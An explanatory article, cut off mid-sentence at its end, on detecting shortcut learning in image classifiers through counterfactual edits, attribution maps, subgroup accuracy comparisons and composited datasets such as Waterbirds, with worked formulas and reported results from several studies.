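# Testing image models for shortcuts by editing images, and the problem of undoing large edits

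## What a shortcut is and how an edit tests for it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, usually with a probability. It learns from pictures that people have labelled, and it can use anything that separates the labels in those pictures, including details that have little to do with what the labels describe. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model comes to depend on such a detail. They can test for a suspected shortcut by editing the detail out of a picture, or into one, and checking whether the model's output changes. This is hard because the edit has to change that detail without changing anything else the model might respond to. An edit that replaces a large region with newly generated content can also be hard to undo, because the new picture may no longer contain the information a second edit would need to restore the original.

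A classifier might read chest X-rays and give a probability of heart disease. Some heart patients have a pacemaker, a battery-powered implant that shows on an X-ray as a bright, hard-edged shape. An enlarged heart, a sign doctors look for, is a matter of degree and harder to pick out. The enlarged heart is the core feature, the content that determines the label. The pacemaker predicts the label because it is used to treat heart disease, but it does not determine the label, since many people with heart disease have no pacemaker. If the classifier relies on the pacemaker, the pacemaker is a shortcut. The classifier is called the tested model, and the separate program that alters the X-rays is called the editor.

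The example is realistic. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) notes that pacemakers, tubes and lines can serve as proxies for the underlying disease, are often easier to identify, and can affect a model's predictions more than the disease does. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier case, a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

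Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses the word for the feature the rule relies on, which is more convenient when the aim is to edit that feature. The problem is also called "spurious correlation" or the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated signals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the research communities using these terms mostly cite their own members.

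### Why a good test score does not rule it out

Developers normally split one collection of images at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This guards against a model that has memorised its training images, but not against one that uses a shortcut, because features that correlate with the label in one part also do so in the other. Suppose 95% of the diseased patients in a collection have a pacemaker and 5% of the healthy ones do. A model that reports disease exactly when it detects a pacemaker will be right 95% of the time in both training and testing. On images in which half of each group has a pacemaker, it will be right half the time.

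In a toy example of a shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the shapes moved. At least three rules would have worked when the layout stayed the same: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

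The gap can be just as wide with real X-rays. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues trained a classifier on data in which every patient with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker and no other patient did. The chance that it ranked a random diseased image above a random healthy one was 0.98 on test images with the same pattern, but 0.58 on balanced images. Guessing would give 0.5.

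A balanced test set would therefore have revealed a problem, but hospitals do not always have one. A drop in the score also does not identify its cause. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to carry text markers, as Weng and colleagues point out, the score cannot show which of the two the model was using.

Nobody can identify shortcuts from the data alone, as Alavi notes, because two different causal structures can produce exactly the same training data but imply that different features will keep predicting the label elsewhere. Someone has to know that an enlarged heart is part of the diagnosis and a pacemaker is a treatment for it. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut is sometimes debatable. A pacemaker is evidence of heart trouble, so a model that ignores it may lose some accuracy in the hospital where it was trained. An edit can measure whether the model relies on the pacemaker, but the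 people who intend to use the model have to decide whether it should.

### The test in steps

Social scientists have long run experiments of this kind on people. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, recalls a study that sent out identical résumés for a laboratory job under the name "John" or "Jennifer". University faculty favoured John. Since only the name differed, the name made the difference. For an image classifier the procedure runs as follows:

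1. State the hypothesis. For example: the presence of a pacemaker raises this model's output for heart disease.
2. Take an image and change that feature, leaving everything else as it was. This is a counterfactual edit.
3. Run the tested model on the original and on the edited image.
4. Subtract one output from the other.
5. Repeat over many images and average.

Write $f$ for the tested model's output, here the probability of heart disease, $x_i^{1}$ for image number $i$ with a pacemaker and $x_i^{0}$ for the same image without one. One of the two is the real X-ray and the other comes from the editor. The effect of the pacemaker on that image is

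$$\Delta_i = f(x_i^{1}) - f(x_i^{0}),$$

and the average effect over $n$ images is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i .$$

Weng and colleagues illustrate their editor, FastDiME, with an X-ray that shows a pacemaker. The classifier gives the original image a 0.80 probability of disease and the image with the pacemaker edited out 0.19, so the effect is 0.80 − 0.19 = 0.61. If the editor removed only the pacemaker, most of the apparent evidence of disease in this X-ray came from the device. One image chosen as an illustration is little evidence of how the model behaves in general, so the test averages the effect over many images.

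The average has a standard form in the literature. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a feature $C$ on the output for an image $I$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and $do$ indicates that someone sets the feature rather than observing it. *CEBaB* (2022), which deals with text models, calculates the effect on a single input by subtracting the original output from the edited one, so removing the pacemaker would give −0.61. Either sign convention works as long as it is used consistently.

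A correlation in the training data makes a shortcut possible, but only a test on the model can establish whether the model takes it. An effect of zero is therefore informative. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in pictures where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, so the network could have used colour as a shortcut. When they switched the colour of each bar and changed nothing else, the predictions stayed the same, so the effect was zero. With enough training data, the network had learned to use orientation.

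### Which number to compare

Signed differences can cancel when averaged. If the pacemaker raises the output by 0.3 on half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 on the rest, the average effect is zero even though the model responds to the device. Averaging the absolute differences gives 0.3, but because an absolute difference is never negative, every small disturbance that the editor causes raises the average. The average therefore needs a baseline, and Alavi uses the change that irrelevant edits produce.

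Probabilities have their own weakness in that they bunch up near 0 and 1. A model computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores to probabilities. The logit margin is the raw score for one class minus the score for its rival. With two classes it equals $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. In the pacemaker illustration, it goes from 1.39 to −1.45, a change of 2.84. If an edit lowers a probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the change looks negligible, but the margin drops by 2.3, enough to take a probability of 0.80 down to 0.28.

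The flip rate is a cruder measure, the share of edited images on which the predicted label changes. With a cut-off at 0.5, the pacemaker illustration counts as a flip. The measure is easy to explain and can reveal a shortcut that accuracy doesn't. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) planted a correlation, at ten different strengths, between fluid around the lungs and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They trained a classifier on each version and then edited the direction. The flip rate rose from 11% with no planted correlation to 47% with the strongest, while the ranking score on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten classifiers. Since 11% of predictions flipped even without a planted shortcut, zero is not the right baseline for a flip rate.

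The flip rate's main fault is that it can miss shortcuts when there are several. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial shortcuts, including a corner patch, a colour tint and a border. Changing one shortcut seldom changed the label, because the other seven still supported the original one. In three of five training runs, a test based on the flip rate detected none of the shortcuts, while a test based on the logit margin detected all eight. Where the raw scores are available, the margin is the better measure, and the flip rate is best used as a supplement.

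### Observing, intervening and asking about one image

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. All three apply to the X-ray classifier.

Seeing means asking how high the model's output is on images that contain a pacemaker. Stored results can answer that, but a high output could come from the device or from the heart disease that many of these patients have. Doing means asking how the output would change, on average, if someone removed the pacemakers. Pearl argues that observation alone can't answer this question without an intervention or assumptions about what causes what. Imagining means asking about a particular case after the fact, such as what the model would have output for an image that scored 0.80 if the pacemaker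 had not been there.

In medicine, the last question is hard to answer because a patient who took aspirin and recovered cannot go back and not take it. One of the two outcomes stays unknown, so researchers rely on averages over groups. A trained classifier, however, can process the image with the pacemaker and then without it. The first run does not affect the second, so researchers can observe both outputs.

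No X-ray exists of the same chest at the same moment without the device, so the editor has to generate one. The uncertainty is therefore about the image rather than the patient, as it would be in a drug trial, and this is why so much of the research on the test is about editors.

### How this differs from counterfactual explanation

Counterfactual explanation is a related method with a confusingly similar name. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) defines a counterfactual explanation as a minimally altered input that produces a different outcome. A program finds one by searching all inputs $x'$ that receive the other label for the one closest to the original input $x$. For a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the search might turn "I loved the movie" into "I hated the movie".

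In a shortcut test, researchers choose a change to the input, such as removing a pacemaker, and observe how the output changes. In a search for a counterfactual explanation, they instead choose the output change first and look for an input change that produces it. Weng and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that they change the shortcut, whereas an ordinary counterfactual explanation changes the label the model is predicting.

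A successful search always ends with a different label, so the new label is not evidence of anything. A person has to look at the image and interpret what the search changed. In the pacemaker example, the search changed a region that included the device but did not single it out. A shortcut test, by contrast, can find no effect and so contradict the hypothesis. Searching is more useful when nobody has a hypothesis to test yet.

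### What makes an edit valid

The subtraction means what it should only if the edit meets three conditions:

1. The feature has changed. The pacemaker is gone, wires included.
2. The core feature is intact. The heart has the size and shape it had before.
3. Nothing else has changed that matters to the tested model.

An edit that fails to change a feature hides any shortcut based on that feature. Cooke and colleagues built an editor that adds medical findings to X-rays from written requests. When they asked for lung nodules, radiologists found nodules in only 70% of the results. If the failed edits don't change the tested model's output, a true effect of 0.60 would be measured as 0.42.

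Damage to the core feature can have the opposite effect, making a model appear to use a shortcut when it doesn't. For example, an editor trained on hospital data in which pacemakers and large hearts often occur together might shrink the heart as it removes the pacemaker. The model's predicted probability of disease then falls, as it should for a smaller heart. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own method. Testers therefore often use a validator, a person or second model that checks whether each edit succeeded and left the core feature unchanged, though validators also make mistakes.

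Unrequested changes elsewhere in the image also make the result harder to interpret. Cooke and colleagues' editor tended to add an enlarged heart whatever the request. An enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50% of the images for most other findings, and in 92% when the request was for fluid in the lungs, where it makes medical sense. If the editor adds an enlarged heart along with a requested lung mass, either change could have caused a jump in the tested model's output for pneumonia.

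Published checks cover much of this list. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), annotators judged whether edits to photographs of faces had correctly changed the person's apparent sex and preserved the other attributes. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) uses a stricter standard. Two readers, who did not know which editor had produced an image, passed an edit only if the image was usable, the requested change was complete, nothing else had visibly changed and there were no structural faults.

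The third condition, however, concerns what the tested model responds to, and human readers can judge only what they can see. A slight blur over the whole image may be harmless, while a faint trace of the editing process may affect the result. Cooke and colleagues warn that their images could contain changes that readers can't see but that would still distort a shortcut test. Builders of editors often also report cycle consistency, which means that an edit followed by its inverse gives back the original image. The list omits this property because the test only compares the outputs on two images and never needs to reverse the edit.

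## Attribution maps and subgroup comparisons: evidence without changing the feature

Researchers have two ways to look for a shortcut without editing images. An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image by its contribution to the model's output, and is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. A subgroup comparison compares the model's accuracy on images with the suspected feature to its accuracy on images without it. Both methods use existing images, so neither depends on the quality of an edit. Both are often regarded as merely correlational evidence, though this description fits subgroup comparisons better than attribution maps.

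### How attribution maps get their scores

A gradient map is the simplest kind. It records, for each pixel, how quickly the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. With $f$ for the model's raw score for a class and $x_p$ for the brightness of pixel $p$, the pixel's score is

$$s_p = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right| .$$

Training a network already requires derivatives of this sort, so the same software can produce the whole map in one backward pass.

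A gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose a classifier's output is the total evidence for a pacemaker, capped at 1, and an X-ray contains 2 units of evidence. Making the device slightly fainter leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero, yet removing the device would lower the output to 0. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient over a series of images from a blank one to the real X-ray, including those with less than 1 unit of evidence, where the gradient is not zero.

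Grad-CAM produces a coarser map. It suits convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of small grids called channels, each responding to some pattern such as an edge or a texture. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted channels cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

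$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

It then stretches the result to the size of the image. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last grid for a 224-pixel image is 7 by 7. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a thin wire shares its score with the tissue around it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output instead of differentiating it. It starts from the raw score and works backwards through the network, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In the basic form that Delzer and Bender give, neuron $i$ receives

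$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j ,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $R_j$ is the share that $j$ has to divide. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the scores of all the pixels add up to the model's output.

Two correctly computed attribution maps of the same image can differ because their methods measure different things. Suppose a toy model's score is $2a + b$, where $a$ measures the pacemaker and $b$ the size of the heart. For an image with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, the score is 2.3. The gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, is 2 for the pacemaker and 1 for the heart in every image. LRP, which divides this image's score between the features, gives the pacemaker 1.8 and the heart 0.5.

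Some methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output falls. RISE covers many parts at once with random masks, then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the output high.

### How a subgroup comparison works

When the label and the feature each have two values, the images fall into four groups. One of Delzer and Bender's tasks was to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones in photographs with a watermark. In the training data, 98% of the smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the unsmiling faces had a faint one. The two groups that break this pattern, smiling faces with a faint watermark and unsmiling faces with a bold one, each made up 1% of the data. A model that relies on the watermark will fail on exactly those two groups.

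Ordinary accuracy does not show this, so Delzer and Bender computed accuracy within each group and reported the average of the four group accuracies and the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. The table gives their results for four tasks with the same 98% correlation. The validation images also had this correlation, and the group accuracies come from separate test images.

| Task | Feature correlated with the label | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
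|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's slides | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond or not | Sex of the person | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |

In the first row, the model was almost always right when the background matched the label and almost always wrong when it did not. The effect was weaker in the last row, which fits the idea that networks tend to learn simple features, since a person's apparent sex is harder to extract from a photograph than the brightness of a background.

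A gap between groups does not prove a shortcut, because some groups may simply be harder. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) trained one model on data with a planted correlation and another on roughly balanced data, then measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. For a ResNet detecting fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the suspected feature, the gap was 41 points after the biased training and 12 after the balanced training. For tumour detection, with the hospital as the feature, the gap was 40 points after the biased training and 28 after the balanced training, so more than half of it was present even without the planted correlation.

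The comparison also needs enough images in the rare groups. Delzer and Bender deliberately used small datasets, and their validation sets had only two images from each rare group, so accuracy on each of these groups could only be 0, 50 or 100%. If the correlation is perfect, as in the pacemaker data that Weng and colleagues used, the rare groups are empty and the comparison is impossible without collecting more images.

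### How far the label "correlational" fits

It fits subgroup comparisons exactly, because in Pearl's terms the analyst is only seeing. It fits attribution maps much less well. A gradient is the limit of a small experiment, in which one pixel gets slightly brighter, every other pixel stays the same, and the change in the output is the result:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{f(x+\varepsilon e_p)-f(x)}{\varepsilon},$$

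where $e_p$ is an image that is 1 at pixel $p$ and 0 elsewhere. The brightness of that pixel is the only thing that could have caused the change. Occlusion is an intervention in the plainest sense, since it alters the picture and runs the model again.

These methods do not change the property in the hypothesis. The hypothesis is about a pacemaker, and to remove it an editor has to change thousands of pixels together so that they show what the chest would have looked like without it. Brightening one pixel does not do this. A grey patch removes the pacemaker, but it also removes the lung behind it and adds a grey area that was not in the original image. Attribution gives causal information about pixels, and someone still has to work out what that information implies about the pacemaker.

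### Why a map or a gap can leave the feature open

That step is hardest when several features share a region. In the hair-colour task, blond hair is the core feature and the person's sex is the suspected shortcut. Delzer and Bender list hairstyle among the visible signs of sex in these photographs, along with beards, make-up and chin shape. A heatmap concentrated on the hair would therefore fit either a model that uses colour, as it should, or one that uses hairstyle. Editing the colour while keeping the style would distinguish the two.

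Other features have no location. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to tell AI-generated pictures from genuine photographs in marketplace reviews. It scored 0.9999 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But the genuine photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, so the detector had largely been recognising the file format. Compression leaves traces across the whole image, so a heatmap has no particular object to outline. Converting the files exposed the shortcut because it changed the suspected property directly.

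They then retrained the detector with the generated images converted to WebP, and it learned another shortcut. It gave generated images in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being AI-generated. The genuine photographs still carried traces of an earlier conversion by the website, and the new model had apparently learned to distinguish these from traces of the researchers' own conversion. Performance on original files recovered only when both classes went through the same final conversion.

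Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, found another whole-image cue in detectors of edited photographs. The edits came from an AI editor that redraws the entire picture even when asked to change one object. For each of 630 edits, the team made two composites. One pasted only the changed area into the original photograph, and the other restored that area in the editor's output, which undid the visible edit. A detector called TruFor, which the team had trained on this editor's output, rated the restored picture as more likely to be edited than an original 82% of the time, compared with 72% for the composite containing the actual edit and 50% expected by chance. The detector was responding mainly to traces of the redrawing, so a heatmap centred on the edited object would have been misleading.

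Subgroup comparisons can test features that have no specific location in an image, but they cannot separate features that always occur together. In the tumour data, the hospital that supplied a slide also determines its staining, scanner, colour calibration and resolution, so a gap in accuracy between hospitals does not show which of these caused it. An analyst could divide the groups further with enough images in which one of these features varies without the others, but if no such images exist, someone has to create them.

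A map that looks sensible is also weak evidence that a model is sound. Delzer and Bender point out that a model with a shortcut may produce acceptable heatmaps for some images because those images lack the shortcut feature. An auditor would have to check many maps before drawing a conclusion.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations would alert users to an artefact they did not know to look for. They planted artefacts in training images so that the models verifiably relied on them, then tried attribution maps, methods based on human-defined concepts, and rankings of the most influential training images. All three were ineffective when the artefact was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to an artefact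 in models that did not rely on it. Later studies have more often checked individual maps against the model's behaviour, with less uniformly bad results.

### Checking maps by removing what they highlight

If a region matters to the model, removing it should change the output more than removing another region of the same size. Kuturin and colleagues applied this test to 17 maps of their final detector, using 200 photographs with local AI edits and 60 fully generated images. They blurred regions in the order each map ranked them, averaged the fall in the detector's raw score, and subtracted the same figure for a random map. Two of the 17 maps, a blob in the centre of the frame and an outline of the edges in the picture, were controls made without using the detector.

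Twelve maps beat the random map on the edited photographs, and eight did on the generated images. On the edited photographs, RISE and occlusion beat it by about 0.18 and integrated gradients by 0.12. None of the three methods related to Grad-CAM showed an advantage on either set. The detector is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, so this failure may not apply to convolutional networks, which Grad-CAM suits best. The test somewhat favors occlusion, because both work by covering patches.

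The results depended heavily on the detector. An earlier version had labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and on that version no map beat the random one. Its output barely changed whatever the researchers removed, so there was little for a map to explain. The results also depended on how the researchers filled the removed regions. On the earlier version, using the average colour instead of a blur turned the advantage of one family of maps into a disadvantage.

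A heatmap's bright area can fall on the right object, which is what people usually check, without reflecting anything about the model. The study also measured how well each map overlapped with the part of the photograph that the AI editor had been told to change. By one standard measure, the blob in the centre scored 0.46 and occlusion 0.26, because edits tend to be near the middle of the frame. But the blob failed the removal test, which occlusion passed.

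Removing any region of an image can change a model's verdict, and Nguyen and colleagues measured how often this happens. One of their models explains why it judged a photograph edited and draws boxes around the evidence. The boxes are part of the model's answer, not an attribution map, but they can be tested the same way. The team took photographs that the model had judged edited, filled the boxed region with new content, saved the file again and asked the model again. Saving the file again without removing anything changed 16.7% of the verdicts on edited photographs. Removing a random region of the same shape changed 36.9%, and removing the boxed region changed 76.6%.

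Removing the boxed region reversed the model's verdict about 40 percentage points more often than removing a random region, with a 95% interval of 32 to 47. Without the random region, which serves as a placebo edit, the effect would have looked almost twice as large. The model did depend on the regions it boxed, but its ability to tell edited from authentic photographs was close to chance. When it wrongly labeled an authentic photograph as edited, removing the boxed region reversed the verdict 67.6% of the time, so an explanation can correctly identify what the model relied on even when the verdict is wrong.

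Achara and colleagues applied removal directly to suspected shortcuts. Their method compares the attribution maps of three networks: the audited model, a model trained for the same task on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. They count a region as a shortcut region if the audited model's map resembles the attribute model's map there in ways that the balanced model's map does not account for. They find task regions by the corresponding comparison with the balanced model. The auditor has to name the attribute in advance, so the method cannot discover unsuspected shortcuts.

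Each image was divided into 256 cells, and 32 of them were covered. One model was a ResNet that told land birds from water birds, with the background as the planted shortcut. Covering task regions lowered its accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random cells, so the task regions evidently mattered. Covering shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points. These figures come from attribution maps averaged over groups of similar images. If covering the shortcut regions had removed the shortcut, the gap between the best and worst subgroups should have shrunk, but it grew by 1.7 points. Across the five datasets, the gap sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened. For a transformer that read chest X-rays, it narrowed by 7.3 points with the group-averaged maps and widened by 3.2 with maps for individual images.

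Achara and colleagues consider these masking tests inconclusive, partly because images with holes in them are unlike anything in the model's training data. Covering an eighth of a photograph also leaves most of a lake in view, so the model can still use the background. A weak effect from masking is therefore poor evidence that the shortcut is weak.

Scaling the network's internal signals down at shortcut regions and up at task regions gave clearer results. For the chest X-ray transformer, this narrowed the gap by 12.8 points, while scaling down signals at shuffled locations had no effect on the gap, so the maps did contain useful information about location. On the tumour and skin-lesion images, scaling down the shortcut regions alone did not reliably help. The researchers attribute this to staining, colour and texture being spread over the whole picture.

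### Using maps to find something to test

Before running an edit test, somebody has to suspect a particular shortcut, such as a pacemaker. The best argument for attribution maps is that they need neither a hypothesis nor an editor, and can draw attention to a feature nobody had considered. Delzer and Bender describe a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, which researchers discovered from attribution maps.

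Inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, so Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the method behind the horse discovery, groups similar maps into clusters. A person then looks at a few examples from each cluster and tries to infer what the model was using. When Delzer and Bender ran SpRAy on the tumour data, it separated out images with a black bar across them. The bar came from one hospital and, in their sample, appeared only on images of healthy tissue. In the hair-colour data, the clusters often followed the background colour. Delzer and Bender had planted neither feature, and these clusters obscured the shortcut they had planted, but both features would be good candidates for an auditor's edit test.

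SpRAy was much less dependable at labelling images. It sorted the square images by background brightness almost perfectly, but it found no usable division by sex in the hair-colour data, and in one small group of the smiling data only 20% of its labels were right. Even the successes took a lot of manual adjustment by people who knew what they were looking for, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without that knowledge would have reached the same clusters.

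Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, combine attribution with generated edits. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, applies to classifiers that take both an image and a text, such as an X-ray and its report. It first searches for a nearby image and text that together change the prediction. It then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited inputs. Let $v(I,T)$ be the score of the original prediction with both originals in place, $v(I)$ the score with only the original image, $v(T)$ with only the original text, and $v(\varnothing)$ with neither. The score is the log-odds of the original prediction. The shares of the image, the text and their interaction are

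$$\Phi_I=v(I)-v(\varnothing),\qquad \Phi_T=v(T)-v(\varnothing),$$

$$\Phi_{IT}=v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing).$$

Suppose the four scores are 2.0, 1.3, −1.2 and −1.5. The image accounts for 2.8, the text for 0.3 and the interaction for 0.4, which add up to the total change of 3.5. The classifier depended mostly on the image, and the edited image shows which part of it changed. If that part is a hospital marker and not the lungs, a reviewer knows what to investigate.

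The team tested the method on shortcuts they had planted, including a small corner marker on pictures of digits and a hospital mark burned into chest X-rays. They flagged predictions whose shares looked unusual beside those of a reference group. When they compared a random prediction that followed a shortcut with a random one that did not, the first ranked as more unusual 98.7% of the time for the digits and every time for the X-rays. InterSHAP, an existing attribution method that separates image, text and interaction without generating edits, did almost as well, at 98.5% and 100%. The edits were more useful for locating the shortcut. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the planted mark, they scored 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays, while the best attribution method the team compared scored 0.56 and 0.15.

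These tests involved only 10 to 15 candidate images per group, and the planted image shortcuts were rare, appearing in 2% of the digit pictures and 6% of the X-rays. Rarity helps a method that looks for unusual predictions. If most diseased patients in a dataset have a pacemaker, predictions that rely on it are not unusual, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss common shortcuts. Like other counterfactual explanations, the method produces a hypothesis about which feature the model relies on, and that hypothesis still has to be tested.

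Delzer and Bender's main experiment compared the two approaches on a different task, repairing a model that already has a shortcut. Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, find the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut and make the network less sensitive to it. They need labels for which images contain the feature, which can come from people or from clusters of attribution maps. A third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates edits that change the model's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. For example, a smiling face with an altered watermark is still labeled as smiling.

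CFKD achieved the highest average group accuracy on six of nine datasets, even when the other methods had correct feature labels. On the smiling task with the 98% correlation, it raised that accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6%. RR-ClArC reached 68.7% with correct labels and 57.0% with labels from SpRAy. CFKD doesn't need these labels, so its result was the same in both cases.

The comparison favours CFKD in one respect, because its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. The experiment measured repair, so it does not directly show whether maps or edits are better at detecting a shortcut. It does suggest that images in which the shortcut varies while the core feature stays fixed are useful, if the edits are good. CFKD did not improve average group accuracy on one version of the tumour data, and Delzer and Bender could not find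 out why. The edited slides looked plausible to them, but they had no correct versions for comparison.

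## Exact edits to composited images

Researchers can know exactly what an edit has changed if they assemble the test images themselves. For example, they can cut a bird out of one photograph, paste it onto a scene from another, and keep both parts. To change the background, they paste the same bird onto a different scene. The bird's pixels are the same in both versions, so they don't need to check whether the edit damaged it.

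Write $b$ for the bird photograph, $s$ for the scene, and $m$ for a mask that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. The composite is

$$x = m\odot b + (1-m)\odot s ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Replacing the scene $s$ with another scene $s'$ changes the picture by $(1-m)\odot(s'-s)$, which is zero at every pixel of the bird. A watermark is one more layer, which the program can draw or leave out. Undoing the edit is easy too, because the experimenter still has the old scene and can paste it back. The edited picture itself need not contain any trace of what was there before.

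### Waterbirds, UrbanCars and ImageNet-9

The best-known composited image set is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how the images were made. The birds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and the backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scenes. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test images, each kind of bird is split evenly between water and land.

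Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Each picture shows an urban or country type of car in an urban or country scene, beside an object such as a sign or a cow. The scene and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, according to *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024). *ExMap* (2024) reports 4,000 images per class, so if the two shortcuts vary independently, neither matches the car in only about 10 images per class. Compositing lets a tester make as many of these images as the test needs.

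Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, applied the technique to models trained on ordinary photographs with no planted shortcut. They built ImageNet-9 by sorting photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds, taken from other photographs of the same class in one version of the test set (Mixed-Same) and from random classes in another (Mixed-Rand). The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how much a model depends on a fitting background. It was 6 to 14 points for models trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for models trained on the nine classes alone. More accurate models tended to depend on the background less. But for 87.5% of the objects, the team could find a background that made a classifier assign the image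 to the background's class instead of the object's.

The choice of Mixed-Same as the baseline greatly changes the measured effect of a wrong background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Accuracy fell 13.9 points even when the new background had the right class, so comparing Mixed-Rand with the originals would overstate the effect of a wrong background as 19.9 points instead of 6.0. Xiao and colleagues compare composites only with other composites because the composites can have rough edges and traces of the old background.

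### A bird, a background and a watermark

Alavi added a second shortcut, a semi-transparent stock-photo watermark, to the Waterbirds design and called the result Waterbirds-2S. In training, the background agreed with the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90% of the time. Alavi fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on these images in the ordinary way. It scored an average of 98.9% over five runs on test images with the same correlations.

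Because a program controls both features, Alavi could show the network all 5,794 test birds in each of the four combinations. A shortcut is aligned if it indicates the correct label and reversed if it indicates the wrong one.

| Background | Watermark | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 99.6% |
| Aligned | Reversed | 97.3% |
| Reversed | Aligned | 91.9% |
| Reversed | Reversed | 66.5% |

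Reversing the watermark lowers the score by 2.3 points when the background is aligned and by 25.4 points when the background is reversed. A tester who tested the watermark only on birds against their usual backgrounds would conclude that it had little effect.

The logit margin gives a more direct measure. With $z$ for the margin and $y$ for the correct label, Alavi defines the network's reliance on shortcut $j$ as

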